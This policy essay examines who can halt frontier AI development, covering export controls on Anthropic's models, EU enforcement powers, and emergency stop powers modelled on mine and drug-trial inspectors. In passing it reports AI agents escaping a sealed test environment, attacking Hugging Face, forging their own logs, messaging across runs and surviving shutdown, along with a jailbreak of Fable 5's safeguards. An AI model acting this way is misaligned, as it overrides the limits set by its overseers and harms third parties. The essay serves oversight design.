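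Small developers that are exempt from the levy should still have their models tested. A firm that spends very little might still build a model that is good at designing viruses, and the pool could use the larger developers' money to pay for testing it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to choose thresholds that fit the purpose of a rule and to revise them as the technology changes. The levy's threshold is meant to identify companies that can afford to pay, so testing for danger needs a different one. Even free tests would take up a small firm's time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that some start-ups might decide not to launch a product.

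Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers should pay instead of taxpayers, because developers create the risk, profit from the product and know most about what could go wrong. This is a reasonable argument about fairness, but the sums are small for a government. AISI's £60 million costs each person in Britain less than £1 a year. It also seems fair for taxpayers to pay for some of the work, since they benefit when AISI's tests help the intelligence agencies.

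A stronger reason for a levy is that it can grow with the industry. If the five developers doubled their spending on computing, a levy of 0.2% would automatically raise £200 million, while any increase in AISI's budget needs a new decision by ministers. A levy set to raise a fixed total would lose this advantage, but one set at a fixed rate would bring the evaluator less money if a large developer left. Parliament could combine the two by setting a rate of 0.2% and guaranteeing the evaluator at least £100 million. Taxpayers would then pay only when the levy raised less than the guaranteed amount and the reserve was empty.

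## Who can halt a developer's work today?

An evaluator with a guaranteed budget can tell a developer that its model is dangerous, but someone else has to stop the work. In 2026 that was usually the developer. The main exception came in June, when the American government used an export law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

| Who | What they can halt | On what grounds | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
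| AISI and CAISI | Their own tests | Their own judgement | AISI, 28 July 2026 |
| US Commerce Department | Foreigners' access to a model | A claimed risk to national security | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 12 to 30 June 2026 |
| White House | Nothing by order, but it can ask | Security concerns | GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 |
| European Commission | Sale of a model in the EU | A breach of the AI Act or a serious systemic risk | In force since August 2026 |
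| The developer's managers | Training, internal use and release | Their own judgement | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing | None | None |

The institutes can only advise whoever holds these powers. Transformer points out that no one at the AI companies or elsewhere in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

### How the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market

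On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to have a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow fault did not justify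 recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive passed the information to officials, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. With the right prompts, Fable 5 had identified several software weaknesses and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the weakness.

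Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried on the same exploit task produced the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If so, an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, and withdrawing Fable 5 protected nobody from this technique. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and Lutnick gave no reasons that an outsider could weigh against its account.

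The government may also have worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that officials feared this, but the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the concern with it. Hoefer also warns that almost everything known about the case came secondhand, much of it from people with an interest in how the public understood it.

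On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The new filter also interrupts harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had promised Lutnick to work with the government on releasing future models and to report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

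Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to its most capable models, technical staff to work alongside them, and a "significant compute allocation". The computing power would help CAISI, which has a small budget. But if CAISI accepted, a company whose models it tests would be supplying some of its computing power, and AISI has mostly avoided that kind of dependence.

### Was the letter legal?

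Lutnick relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department put interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The other comes from a regulation on military intelligence, which lets the department notify a single company by letter that it needs a licence if its product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

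The lawyers found several reasons to doubt that these powers extended that far. The department had tried to control the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but never the model itself. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export, which is how customers use Fable 5. The military intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, while Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner. Congress is considering a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that some of its members think the department doesn't yet have that power.

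No court has decided the question. In June, Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with software developers in Canada, asked a judge to cancel the order (NDTV, *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*), but it dropped the case after Lutnick withdrew the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). A commerce secretary could therefore send a similar letter at any time. A developer might eventually get the letter overturned in court, but it would probably switch its model off first, as Anthropic did.

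The power's main advantage is speed. Anthropic's models were offline within hours of the letter arriving, whereas a new law takes months and a contested court case can take years. But that speed also lets a secretary act on weak evidence, and nothing required Lutnick to publish his. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided Congress sets up a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Hoefer worries that a series of such letters could become a policy that nobody had debated.

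An export control is also poorly suited to stopping dangerous work inside a company, because it limits who may use a model rather than what the developer does with it. The letter did affect Anthropic's foreign staff, and Mayer Brown thinks that, on a broad reading, a developer might need licences for the foreign engineers who build its systems. But a team of only American citizens could have kept training the model and running its agents.

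### Why OpenAI held back GPT-5.6

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 without being ordered to. In late June, the offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

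OpenAI agreed. It gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and released the model to everyone on 9 July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. He wrote publicly that he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

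Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. That is legally correct, but the request reached OpenAI less than two weeks after Lutnick had taken its main rival's newest models off the market, and OpenAI must have known that he could send it a letter too. A company that wants government contracts also has good reasons to agree to a request. Anthropic was in court at the time over a Pentagon decision to exclude its models from military supply chains, and a divided appeals court later allowed the exclusion, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

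Axios's unnamed source gave a milder explanation, saying that OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic's trouble and that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos. OpenAI may well have been both willing to cooperate and afraid to refuse.

The administration gave conflicting accounts of whether it had approved anything. A source told Axios on 7 July that OpenAI now had a "green light", and a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Yet about a week earlier, Lutnick had written on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. If a model causes harm after this kind of approval, the developer and the government can each blame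 the other.

The White House official cited President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which he said barred compulsory licensing. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is narrower. Its section on new models does not authorise compulsory licences, but the order doesn't forbid them under other laws, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence.

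### How much did CAISI's tests count?

CAISI tested models in both cases, but there is little sign that it influenced the first decision. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and that its director, Chris Fall, received a briefing on what the model could do. The decision then resulted from a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and several business leaders. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic restore access.

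Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI thought highly of safeguards that its own department had treated as a danger to national security. Officials stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments that same month, so the only public account of its opinion comes from Anthropic, the company it was assessing.

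CAISI seems to have mattered more in the decision on GPT-5.6. According to Axios's source, the centre carried out the extra testing before the wide release, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. But the tests may have been a step everyone had to complete, whatever the results. Better evidence of influence would be a release stopped because CAISI found a serious fault, and that happened in neither decision.

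The executive order never names CAISI and doesn't give it a larger part in future decisions. The director of the National Security Agency uses secret tests to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The commerce secretary contributes to the process through the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Transformer reports that CAISI will nonetheless play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards.

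### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has much clearer power to take a model off the market. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, mainly through three articles.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can do this when a developer's documents are not enough to show whether it is obeying the Act. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The developer must provide access to the model, which can include its source code.

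Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the developer comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

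European law therefore gives an evaluator's findings more weight than American law does. The Commission can formally base a decision to remove a model on a report by experts it has appointed, while CAISI's report is advice that Lutnick could ignore. The European process is also fairer to the developer, which can discuss the problem with the Commission first and challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. It will almost certainly be slower than sending a letter, but the powers are too new for anyone to know by how much.

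The AI Act has the same gap as the American export controls. It applies to models on the European market and generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches that market. It would mostly not cover a research model that a developer runs only on its own machines, like the models behind the attack on Hugging Face. A developer could also obey a European recall and still sell the model elsewhere.

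### State laws and bills in Congress

American states have passed several laws on frontier AI, but these mostly produce reports, audits and fines. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which describes how they manage the most serious risks, including those from models they use internally. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is less than AI companies reportedly pay some researchers in a year. It remains unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

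New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban but kept the duties to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

Illinois goes further than California on outside checks. Kalkar and colleagues report that an Illinois law of July 2026 requires large developers to have an independent audit of their catastrophic risks every year from 2028. Connecticut is starting a pilot in which the state can choose up to five independent verification organisations, and California will require AI auditors to register by 2029. An audit law can give auditors access to a developer and let them write a critical report, but requiring an audit does not oblige the developer to stop work if the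 audit goes badly.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would bring more frequent checks nationwide. Evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department would assess every six months whether large developers were reducing catastrophic risks. A broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would put CAISI in charge of licensing evaluators. Developers would have to use one, but Transformer notes that they would not have to follow its recommendations.

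Even a check every six months could miss an emergency. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May and attacked Hugging Face in July, so the whole incident could have fallen between two assessments. An evaluator who arrived in August could have recommended better monitoring, but Hugging Face would already have lost its private code. Like the bill on CAISI, the FRONTIER AI Act will need reintroducing in January 2027 if the outgoing Congress doesn't pass it.

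### The White House accord

In late September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump and signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that, by 8 November, his administration had not said how it would check whether the companies complied. The accord gives no official the legal power to halt a company's work, though a company that broke it could lose the president's goodwill, which may matter to it a great deal.

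Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and leader of the new Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for following up the accord. "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat," he said in October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Force has 120 days to make recommendations, so they should arrive in February 2027. Under its charter, it will reportedly consider whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Meanwhile, it has told developers to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

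Clayton has already given at least one instruction. During testing between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Clayton said that the government "immediately told" Anthropic to help the bodies affected, repair their systems and prevent a repeat. He didn't say what would have happened if Anthropic had refused. Two Democratic members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, doubt that a task force can substitute for a law.

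A duty to report would be valuable, since the government can't respond to something it hasn't heard about. If OpenAI had promptly reported its security alert of 27 June, officials would have had two weeks' warning of the attack on Hugging Face, but they would still have had no obvious legal way to end the evaluation.

Criminal law doesn't fill this gap well, because it usually applies after the harm is done. In his June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. But American hacking laws generally require intent or knowledge, and no one at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. The Justice Department's new AI task force focuses mostly on foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who might misuse American technology, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

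### When developers stop themselves

A developer's own managers can stop any of its work, including a training run that nobody outside knows about. OpenAI's managers used this power in July 2026, when they shut down all work on the family of research models behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their other work after that summer's incidents. So developers sometimes accept a costly delay, at least after an accident, but they decide for themselves when the danger has passed.

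Developers are much less willing to promise a pause in advance. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and left unclear who had the final say or a veto. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on involving internal auditors.

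These scores measure what companies have written down, and a cautious company may have a vague framework. Some vagueness is sensible. Anthropic thinks that no company can currently prevent every attack that gets round its safeguards, so a developer that had promised to withdraw a model after any such attack would have to withdraw nearly every model. But an evaluator can't hold a developer to a statement that it "may consider" pausing, because the developer only has to think about pausing to keep its word.

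Anthropic made a firmer commitment in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The company removed that pledge in February 2026, several months before the summer's incidents. Outsiders never had the power to enforce the pledge, but journalists and employees could have cited it when a pause was due.

The best argument for dropping such a pledge is that pausing alone may achieve little. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a company that stops while its rivals continue could lose years of work and leave the world no safer. They also cite an estimate by The Information that in the eleven months to August 2026 Anthropic made agreements, many of them lasting years, for up to $517 billion of computing. A company with bills that large will find a long pause very hard to afford.

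This argument is much weaker for a short pause after a specific failure. If OpenAI had stopped one evaluation for a week in late June to find out why its agents were sending one another messages, it would probably have kept its place in the industry. Some of the frameworks obscure this difference by measuring a model's risk against what competitors have already released. Stelling and colleagues point out that standards could then fall across the whole industry, as each company justifies its next step by pointing to what another has already done.

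### What can an embedded evaluator do?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the industry should slow down and promised to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details still needed work.

With such access, evaluators could see the training records and internal uses of models that outside tests miss. They could also ask an engineer what an odd result means.

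But the evaluators depend on the developers for access. Anthropic and OpenAI can limit it or stop using the evaluators altogether, the Associated Press reports. Kalkar and colleagues write that within weeks of the promise, disputes over publishing findings were threatening the evaluators' independence, and that critics had asked whether the evaluators would get enough time and information to do good work. OpenAI had the power to cut material from METR and Redwood's report, which shows why the right to publish matters.

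A developer could give an embedded evaluator a contractual right to publish without giving up any control over its models. For instance, the contract could let the evaluator publish any finding after 30 days, with only working attack methods and trade secrets removed, and have someone other than the developer settle disputes over what counts as a trade secret. This would make it much harder for the developer to suppress the evaluator's warnings.

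An embedded evaluator still could not stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that an outsider at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish, and that control requires someone with enough information, independence, authority and time to act. An embedded evaluator gets more information than AISI does, and may get it earlier, but gives up some independence because the company chose who came in, and gains no authority.

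The promise also makes the purpose of public testing less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies are encouraged to hire their own evaluators. One answer is that an institute can compare developers and work with secret intelligence, which an evaluator embedded in a single company can't easily do. But if AISI or an embedded evaluator thought a training run should end immediately, either would have to ask the company to end it.

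## What would give an evaluator the authority to stop work?

A developer that stops its own training run bears the losses from the delay, but if it lets a dangerous run continue, other people may suffer most of the damage. It therefore matters who makes the decision, even if everyone involved is honest and has the same information. An evaluator with stop authority could order a halt without the developer's agreement.

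### When is a halt worth its cost?

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm about a group of agents. Let q be the chance that the alarm is real, H the harm that a halt would avert if it is, and D the cost of the halt. Letting the agents continue costs qH on average, and stopping them costs D, so a halt is worthwhile if:

qH > D

The threshold for q is therefore D ÷ H. If H is $100 million and D is $2 million, someone who counts all the costs should stop the agents when the alarm has more than a 2% chance of being real. All the amounts in this calculation are illustrative.

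Now suppose the developer bears the whole cost of the halt but only a fifth of the harm. It stands to lose $20 million, so its threshold is 10%. If the chance is 5%, a halt would avert $5 million of expected harm at a cost of $2 million. Only $1 million of that harm would have fallen on the developer, so it would lose money by stopping. A law that made the developer pay for all the harm would remove this problem for moderate damage, but not for a disaster that cost more than the company owned.

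An evaluator can also be biased toward stopping work too readily. If the public would blame it for a missed disaster but it faced no consequences for delays, it would be tempted to stop work at the slightest suspicion. It should therefore have to justify stopping work as well as allowing it to continue.

The threshold also rises with the length of the halt, so weak evidence can justify a short halt but not a long one. If a one-week halt costs $2 million, a one-day halt costs about $290,000 and is worth it at a 0.3% chance, provided that a day is long enough to find out whether the alarm is real. A six-month halt would cost $52 million and need a 52% chance.

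In practice nobody can measure q or H well. Jackson and colleagues explain that risk models for nuclear plants rely on engineers specifying in advance how the plant might fail, and that this can't be done for frontier AI. People disagree about the harm even after an incident. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the harm from the summer's AI incidents was negligible and arguably zero (in *Control. Ownership. Perspective*). If H were only $1 million, a $2 million halt would never be worthwhile. But one of Anthropic's models had deleted a real company's records, and someone deciding whether to order a halt during an attack must also consider what the agents might do next.

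### How inspectors stop work in other industries

Inspectors of factories, mines and drug trials already make decisions about stopping work with incomplete evidence. Their powers differ mainly in whether the person who sees the danger can order the work to stop.

| Inspector | Who orders the stop | Trigger | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK workplace inspector | The inspector | The inspector's opinion that there is a risk of serious personal injury | Immediate, or after a set period | To a tribunal, but work stays stopped unless the tribunal suspends the notice |
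| US mine inspector | The inspector | A finding of imminent danger | Immediate | To a review commission within 30 days, with no temporary relief |
| US workplace inspector | A federal court, if the labor secretary asks | Danger of death or serious harm before normal enforcement could remove it | Depends on the secretary and the court | In court; an order made without notice lasts at most five days |
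| FDA drug reviewer | A division director | Several grounds, including unreasonable risk to patients or too little information to judge the risk | By telephone, with written reasons within 30 days | A request that the FDA reconsider |

In Britain, an inspector from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can issue a prohibition notice even if nobody has broken a rule. Parliament has repealed a requirement that the risk be "imminent", according to HSE's *Types of notice*. For less urgent failings, inspectors use improvement notices, which they can issue only for a breach of the law and which give the company at least 21 days to fix it. An appeal suspends an improvement notice but does not automatically suspend a prohibition notice, according to HSE's *Notices*.

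In Britain, a company can't avoid a prohibition notice by briefly stopping work itself. After a major rail accident, Railtrack suspended trains on the affected route, but a court held that an inspector could still prohibit the activity. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer couldn't avoid a notice by pausing an evaluation when the inspector arrived and restarting it the next day. But the British power concerns personal injury, so it presumably wouldn't cover agents that steal data, and an AI evaluator would need a new law.

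Orders from American mine inspectors have even stronger protection against delay. An inspector who finds an imminent danger decides how much of the mine it affects and orders almost everyone out of that area. The inspector must put the order in writing, describe the danger and sign it. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining*, neither the review commission nor the courts can suspend the order while they consider a challenge. The miners' representative can also ask the commission to reinstate an order that an inspector has ended.

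Ordinary American workplaces have a slower system. An inspector who sees an imminent danger must tell the workers and the employer, but can only recommend that the labor secretary seek a court order. OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers* explains that if the secretary has no good reason for failing to seek one, an employee at risk can ask a court to compel the secretary to do so. This protects employers from a mistaken inspector, but it would be too slow for AI emergencies. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets in the five and a half hours between an alert and the first shutdown.

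The FDA can stop a drug trial before it starts. A company must submit its plans and wait 30 days, during which the FDA can impose a clinical hold. If a trial is already running, a hold bars new patients and usually takes existing patients off the drug. The FDA can also hold only part of a trial. According to FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), reviewers normally try to resolve their concerns with the company before imposing a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk.

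Once the FDA puts a drug trial on hold, the company can't resume it until the FDA agrees. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), the FDA should answer the company's complete response to the hold within 30 days, but the trial stays stopped if the answer is late. If all of a drug's trials remain on hold for a year, the FDA may make the application inactive.

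Holds are a routine part of drug development. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* counted 739 applications through 2020 to test plant-based drugs and found that about a quarter were initially put on hold or withdrawn. Plant-based drugs may not be typical, and the figure combines holds with withdrawals. But companies have continued to develop drugs even though the regulator often delays their trials.

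An AI evaluator would need both kinds of power. The FDA's system suits large training runs and releases, which developers plan months ahead. To stop an agent that is already attacking someone, the evaluator would need a power like the mine inspector's.

### Boeing and Credit Suisse

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the power to refuse approval to Boeing's 737 MAX, but it let Boeing's employees do much of the checking. Two of the aircraft crashed, partly because of a flaw in the flight-control system. The crashes killed 346 people and led to a 20-month grounding (Insurance Journal, 2021).

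The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. Yet the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the flight-control software until after the first 737 Max crash, according to *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*. The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had only 47 employees, World of Aviation reports. The House Transportation Committee's majority staff blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", among other causes, in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The FAA had sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

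Small regulators have to delegate some of their work, and an institute with 100 technical staff would also have to rely on a developer's employees for some checks. But it should see the raw evidence on the most dangerous systems, and protect the employees who check those systems from pressure by their managers. The FAA has struggled for years to protect such employees. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2024) found in October that the FAA still had difficulty dealing with allegations of undue pressure within Boeing's manufacturing.

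FINMA, which supervised the Swiss bank Credit Suisse, understood much more of the danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that it had broad powers, used many of them and had raised concerns about the bank for years. It never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA said afterwards that its powers also needed strengthening, so timidity may not be the whole explanation.

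The decision rule suggests another reason. Drastic action against a large bank can start a panic, which makes D enormous, and a supervisor can always hope that one more warning will be enough. An AI evaluator would probably hesitate in the same way if its only power was to close a whole company. It would be much more likely to use a power to stop one evaluation for a day.

### A supervisor inside each laboratory

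Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor whose powers would be limited to large training runs, releases and decisions to let agents outside a sealed environment. The supervisor's team would have the same kind of access as employees, and a pooled fund would pay for its work. The laboratory could not dismiss the supervisor, who would not report to its chief executive.

Under the proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues, a concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the company's board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The laboratory would publish who holds each power and who can override it. For now, they ask laboratories only to publish this information, which a laboratory could do alone. The power to stop work would come later, through a contract and eventually a law. They want a law because a contract "binds least when it matters most".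 A laboratory facing a costly stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad.

The independent body is the weakest part of the plan. Only this body could extend an emergency stop, but the plan describes it as five to seven members who judge what laboratories publish about their decision-making, update their judgements every six months and don't evaluate models. Such a panel could hardly decide at short notice whether a group of agents was still dangerous. It would need technical staff on call, or a separate emergency panel.

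The proposal also has little direct evidence. It uses fifty older practices, from football refereeing to bank supervision, as illustrations, not as proof that the same methods would work for AI. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if laboratories have to keep more records of this kind.

### What the power would need in practice

The authority to stop work needs a written list of events that require an immediate halt. The list could include an agent contacting a real system outside its test, agents in separate runs exchanging messages, and an agent altering its own logs. A supervisor can check for these events without estimating the chance of a disaster.

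American coal mines had a fixed limit of this kind for methane. In a 1991 case before the mine review commission (FMSHRC, *Commission decision Docket WEST 90-238-R*), an inspector testified that he had ordered miners out because methane had exceeded 1.5%, as he believed the rules required. He didn't think that level was an imminent danger in itself, and the judge saw no imminent danger in the ordinary sense. Fixed limits will sometimes stop safe work, but they save an inspector from arguing about the danger while gas builds up. A list of limits will also miss new kinds of failure, so the supervisor needs a general power to act on a reasonable opinion, like the one British inspectors have.

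The **standard of evidence** should rise with the length of the stop. Reasonable suspicion could be enough for 24 hours. The evaluator could extend the stop only if evidence showed that the danger was probably real, or if the developer failed to explain what happened. The FDA already puts the burden of explanation on companies, since it can put a clinical trial on hold when it has too little information to assess the risk.

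The law or contract should also name who may order each stop. British inspectors and mine inspectors decide on the spot, whereas the FDA reserves the decision for division directors, who can't delegate it. An AI supervisor could combine these approaches by letting whoever is on duty order a 24-hour stop but letting only a named director extend it. The director would need a fixed term, and no developer should be able to dismiss them or cut their pay.

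Supervisors need live logs from a system that the agents can't edit, because OpenAI's agents forged some of their own records. Relying on a summary from the developer would repeat the FAA's mistake. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to combine continuous automated monitoring with periodic deep reviews and extra reviews after serious incidents.

Staff must also be on duty at all times to read the alerts. Keeping two people on duty around the clock would take ten staff, who would cost about £1.7 million a year at AISI's top advertised pay, including pension contributions. Separate teams for five developers would cost £8.3 million a year, or 14% of AISI's annual budget, excluding computers and managers. AISI could afford that, but it has about 100 technical staff and would find it difficult to hire 50 more experts.

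The supervisor needs a technical way to halt the agents without help from the developer's managers. It should normally cut off the agents' network access and revoke their passwords without deleting anything, so investigators can still see what happened. Stopping an agent halfway through changing a hospital's database could do damage. HSE lets inspectors defer a notice when interrupting a process would be more dangerous than letting it finish, and an AI supervisor could do the same. The control would also attract hackers, so it should be able to stop agents but not start or change them.

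A stop can fail if nobody knows where every copy is running. Four days after stopping the training and use of the model most responsible for the attack, OpenAI found another version of it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every agent to have a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. An up-to-date register of agents with these details would give the supervisor a list to check.

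**Automatic expiry** protects the developer from an emergency stop that nobody remembers to review. In America, a court's workplace order made without notice can last at most five days, which is a useful model. British prohibition notices and mine orders have no such limit, but the danger from an unguarded machine is usually easier to see than the danger from an AI agent. The supervisor should be able to extend the stop if the developer hasn't explained the problem, so that the developer can't just wait for it to expire.

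An appeal should be quick, and the work should stay stopped until the appeal ends. In 1990 a judge began hearing a challenge to an order at a Utah mine only a week after the inspector issued it, FMSHRC records show. But the review commission did not decide the case until October 1991 (*Secretary of Labor v. Utah Power & Light Company*, 1991). That would be far too slow for AI. An appeal can also correct an order without cancelling it. In *Mr B Singh v HSE*, a British tribunal upheld a prohibition notice but rewrote the reasons for it.

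Anyone who overrides a stop should have to publish their name and reasons. The supervisor should also record decisions not to stop work, so that a later review can look for the kind of hesitation that may have affected FINMA. People at risk could have a right to challenge those decisions, as American workers do.

Finally, **drills** should test the shutdown as well as how fast staff notice a misbehaving agent. Observers could time the shutdown and look for surviving copies of the agent. Counting real stops is a poor substitute, because many stops could mean either that the supervisor is vigilant or that the developer has poor control of its agents.

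### Would it have stopped OpenAI's agents?

The Rosenbacke plan would have given a supervisor several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, but its wording and slow escalation could have kept the supervisor from using them. An internal OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access around 26 May, and a supervisor with live logs could have stopped the affected training runs then. However, the plan gives the supervisor power over "allowing" agents to operate outside a sealed environment, and OpenAI had not allowed it, because the agents had found their own way out. A rule that applied whenever agents got out, with or without permission, would avoid an argument about this.

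The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack. If the manager, the board and the independent body had each taken five days in turn to consider it, the final decision would have come on 12 July, a day after the attack began. The emergency stop therefore has to come before the discussion.

The supervisor's best opportunity came on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations after rebuilding the software store. The leaders responsible for the response still didn't understand what the agents' messages meant, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. Under a rule like the FDA's, OpenAI would have had to explain the messages before restarting. Refusing the restart would have delayed one set of tests and wouldn't have required anyone to spot an attack in progress.

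But this judgement benefits from hindsight. An outside supervisor might also have let the evaluation continue on 27 June, as OpenAI's on-call staff did, especially since AISI too underestimated what agents might do in a hacking test. This is a good reason to have a fixed trigger for stopping, such as any message between separate runs.

### False alarms, scarce experts and rivals

Critics could fairly object that most halts would turn out to be unnecessary. At a 2% threshold, 49 of every 50 alarms that only just justify a halt are false. Fifty halts at $2 million each would cost $100 million and avert one $100 million disaster, so the policy would break even. But nearly every halt would look foolish, and everyone involved would press the supervisor to ignore the next alarm.

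Short, narrow halts make this much easier to accept. In the same example, fifty one-day halts would cost about $14 million. Stopping an internal evaluation also interrupts no customers, whereas withdrawing Fable 5 affected hundreds of millions of people. D is therefore usually much lower for internal work, which is a good reason to give evaluators power over internal tests before giving them power over products.

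The shortage of competent staff is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues consider increasing the number of auditors without lowering their quality a major challenge. They suggest accrediting auditors at several levels and letting organisations with different skills work together. They also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. The waiting periods would strengthen independence but temporarily exclude some of the best candidates.

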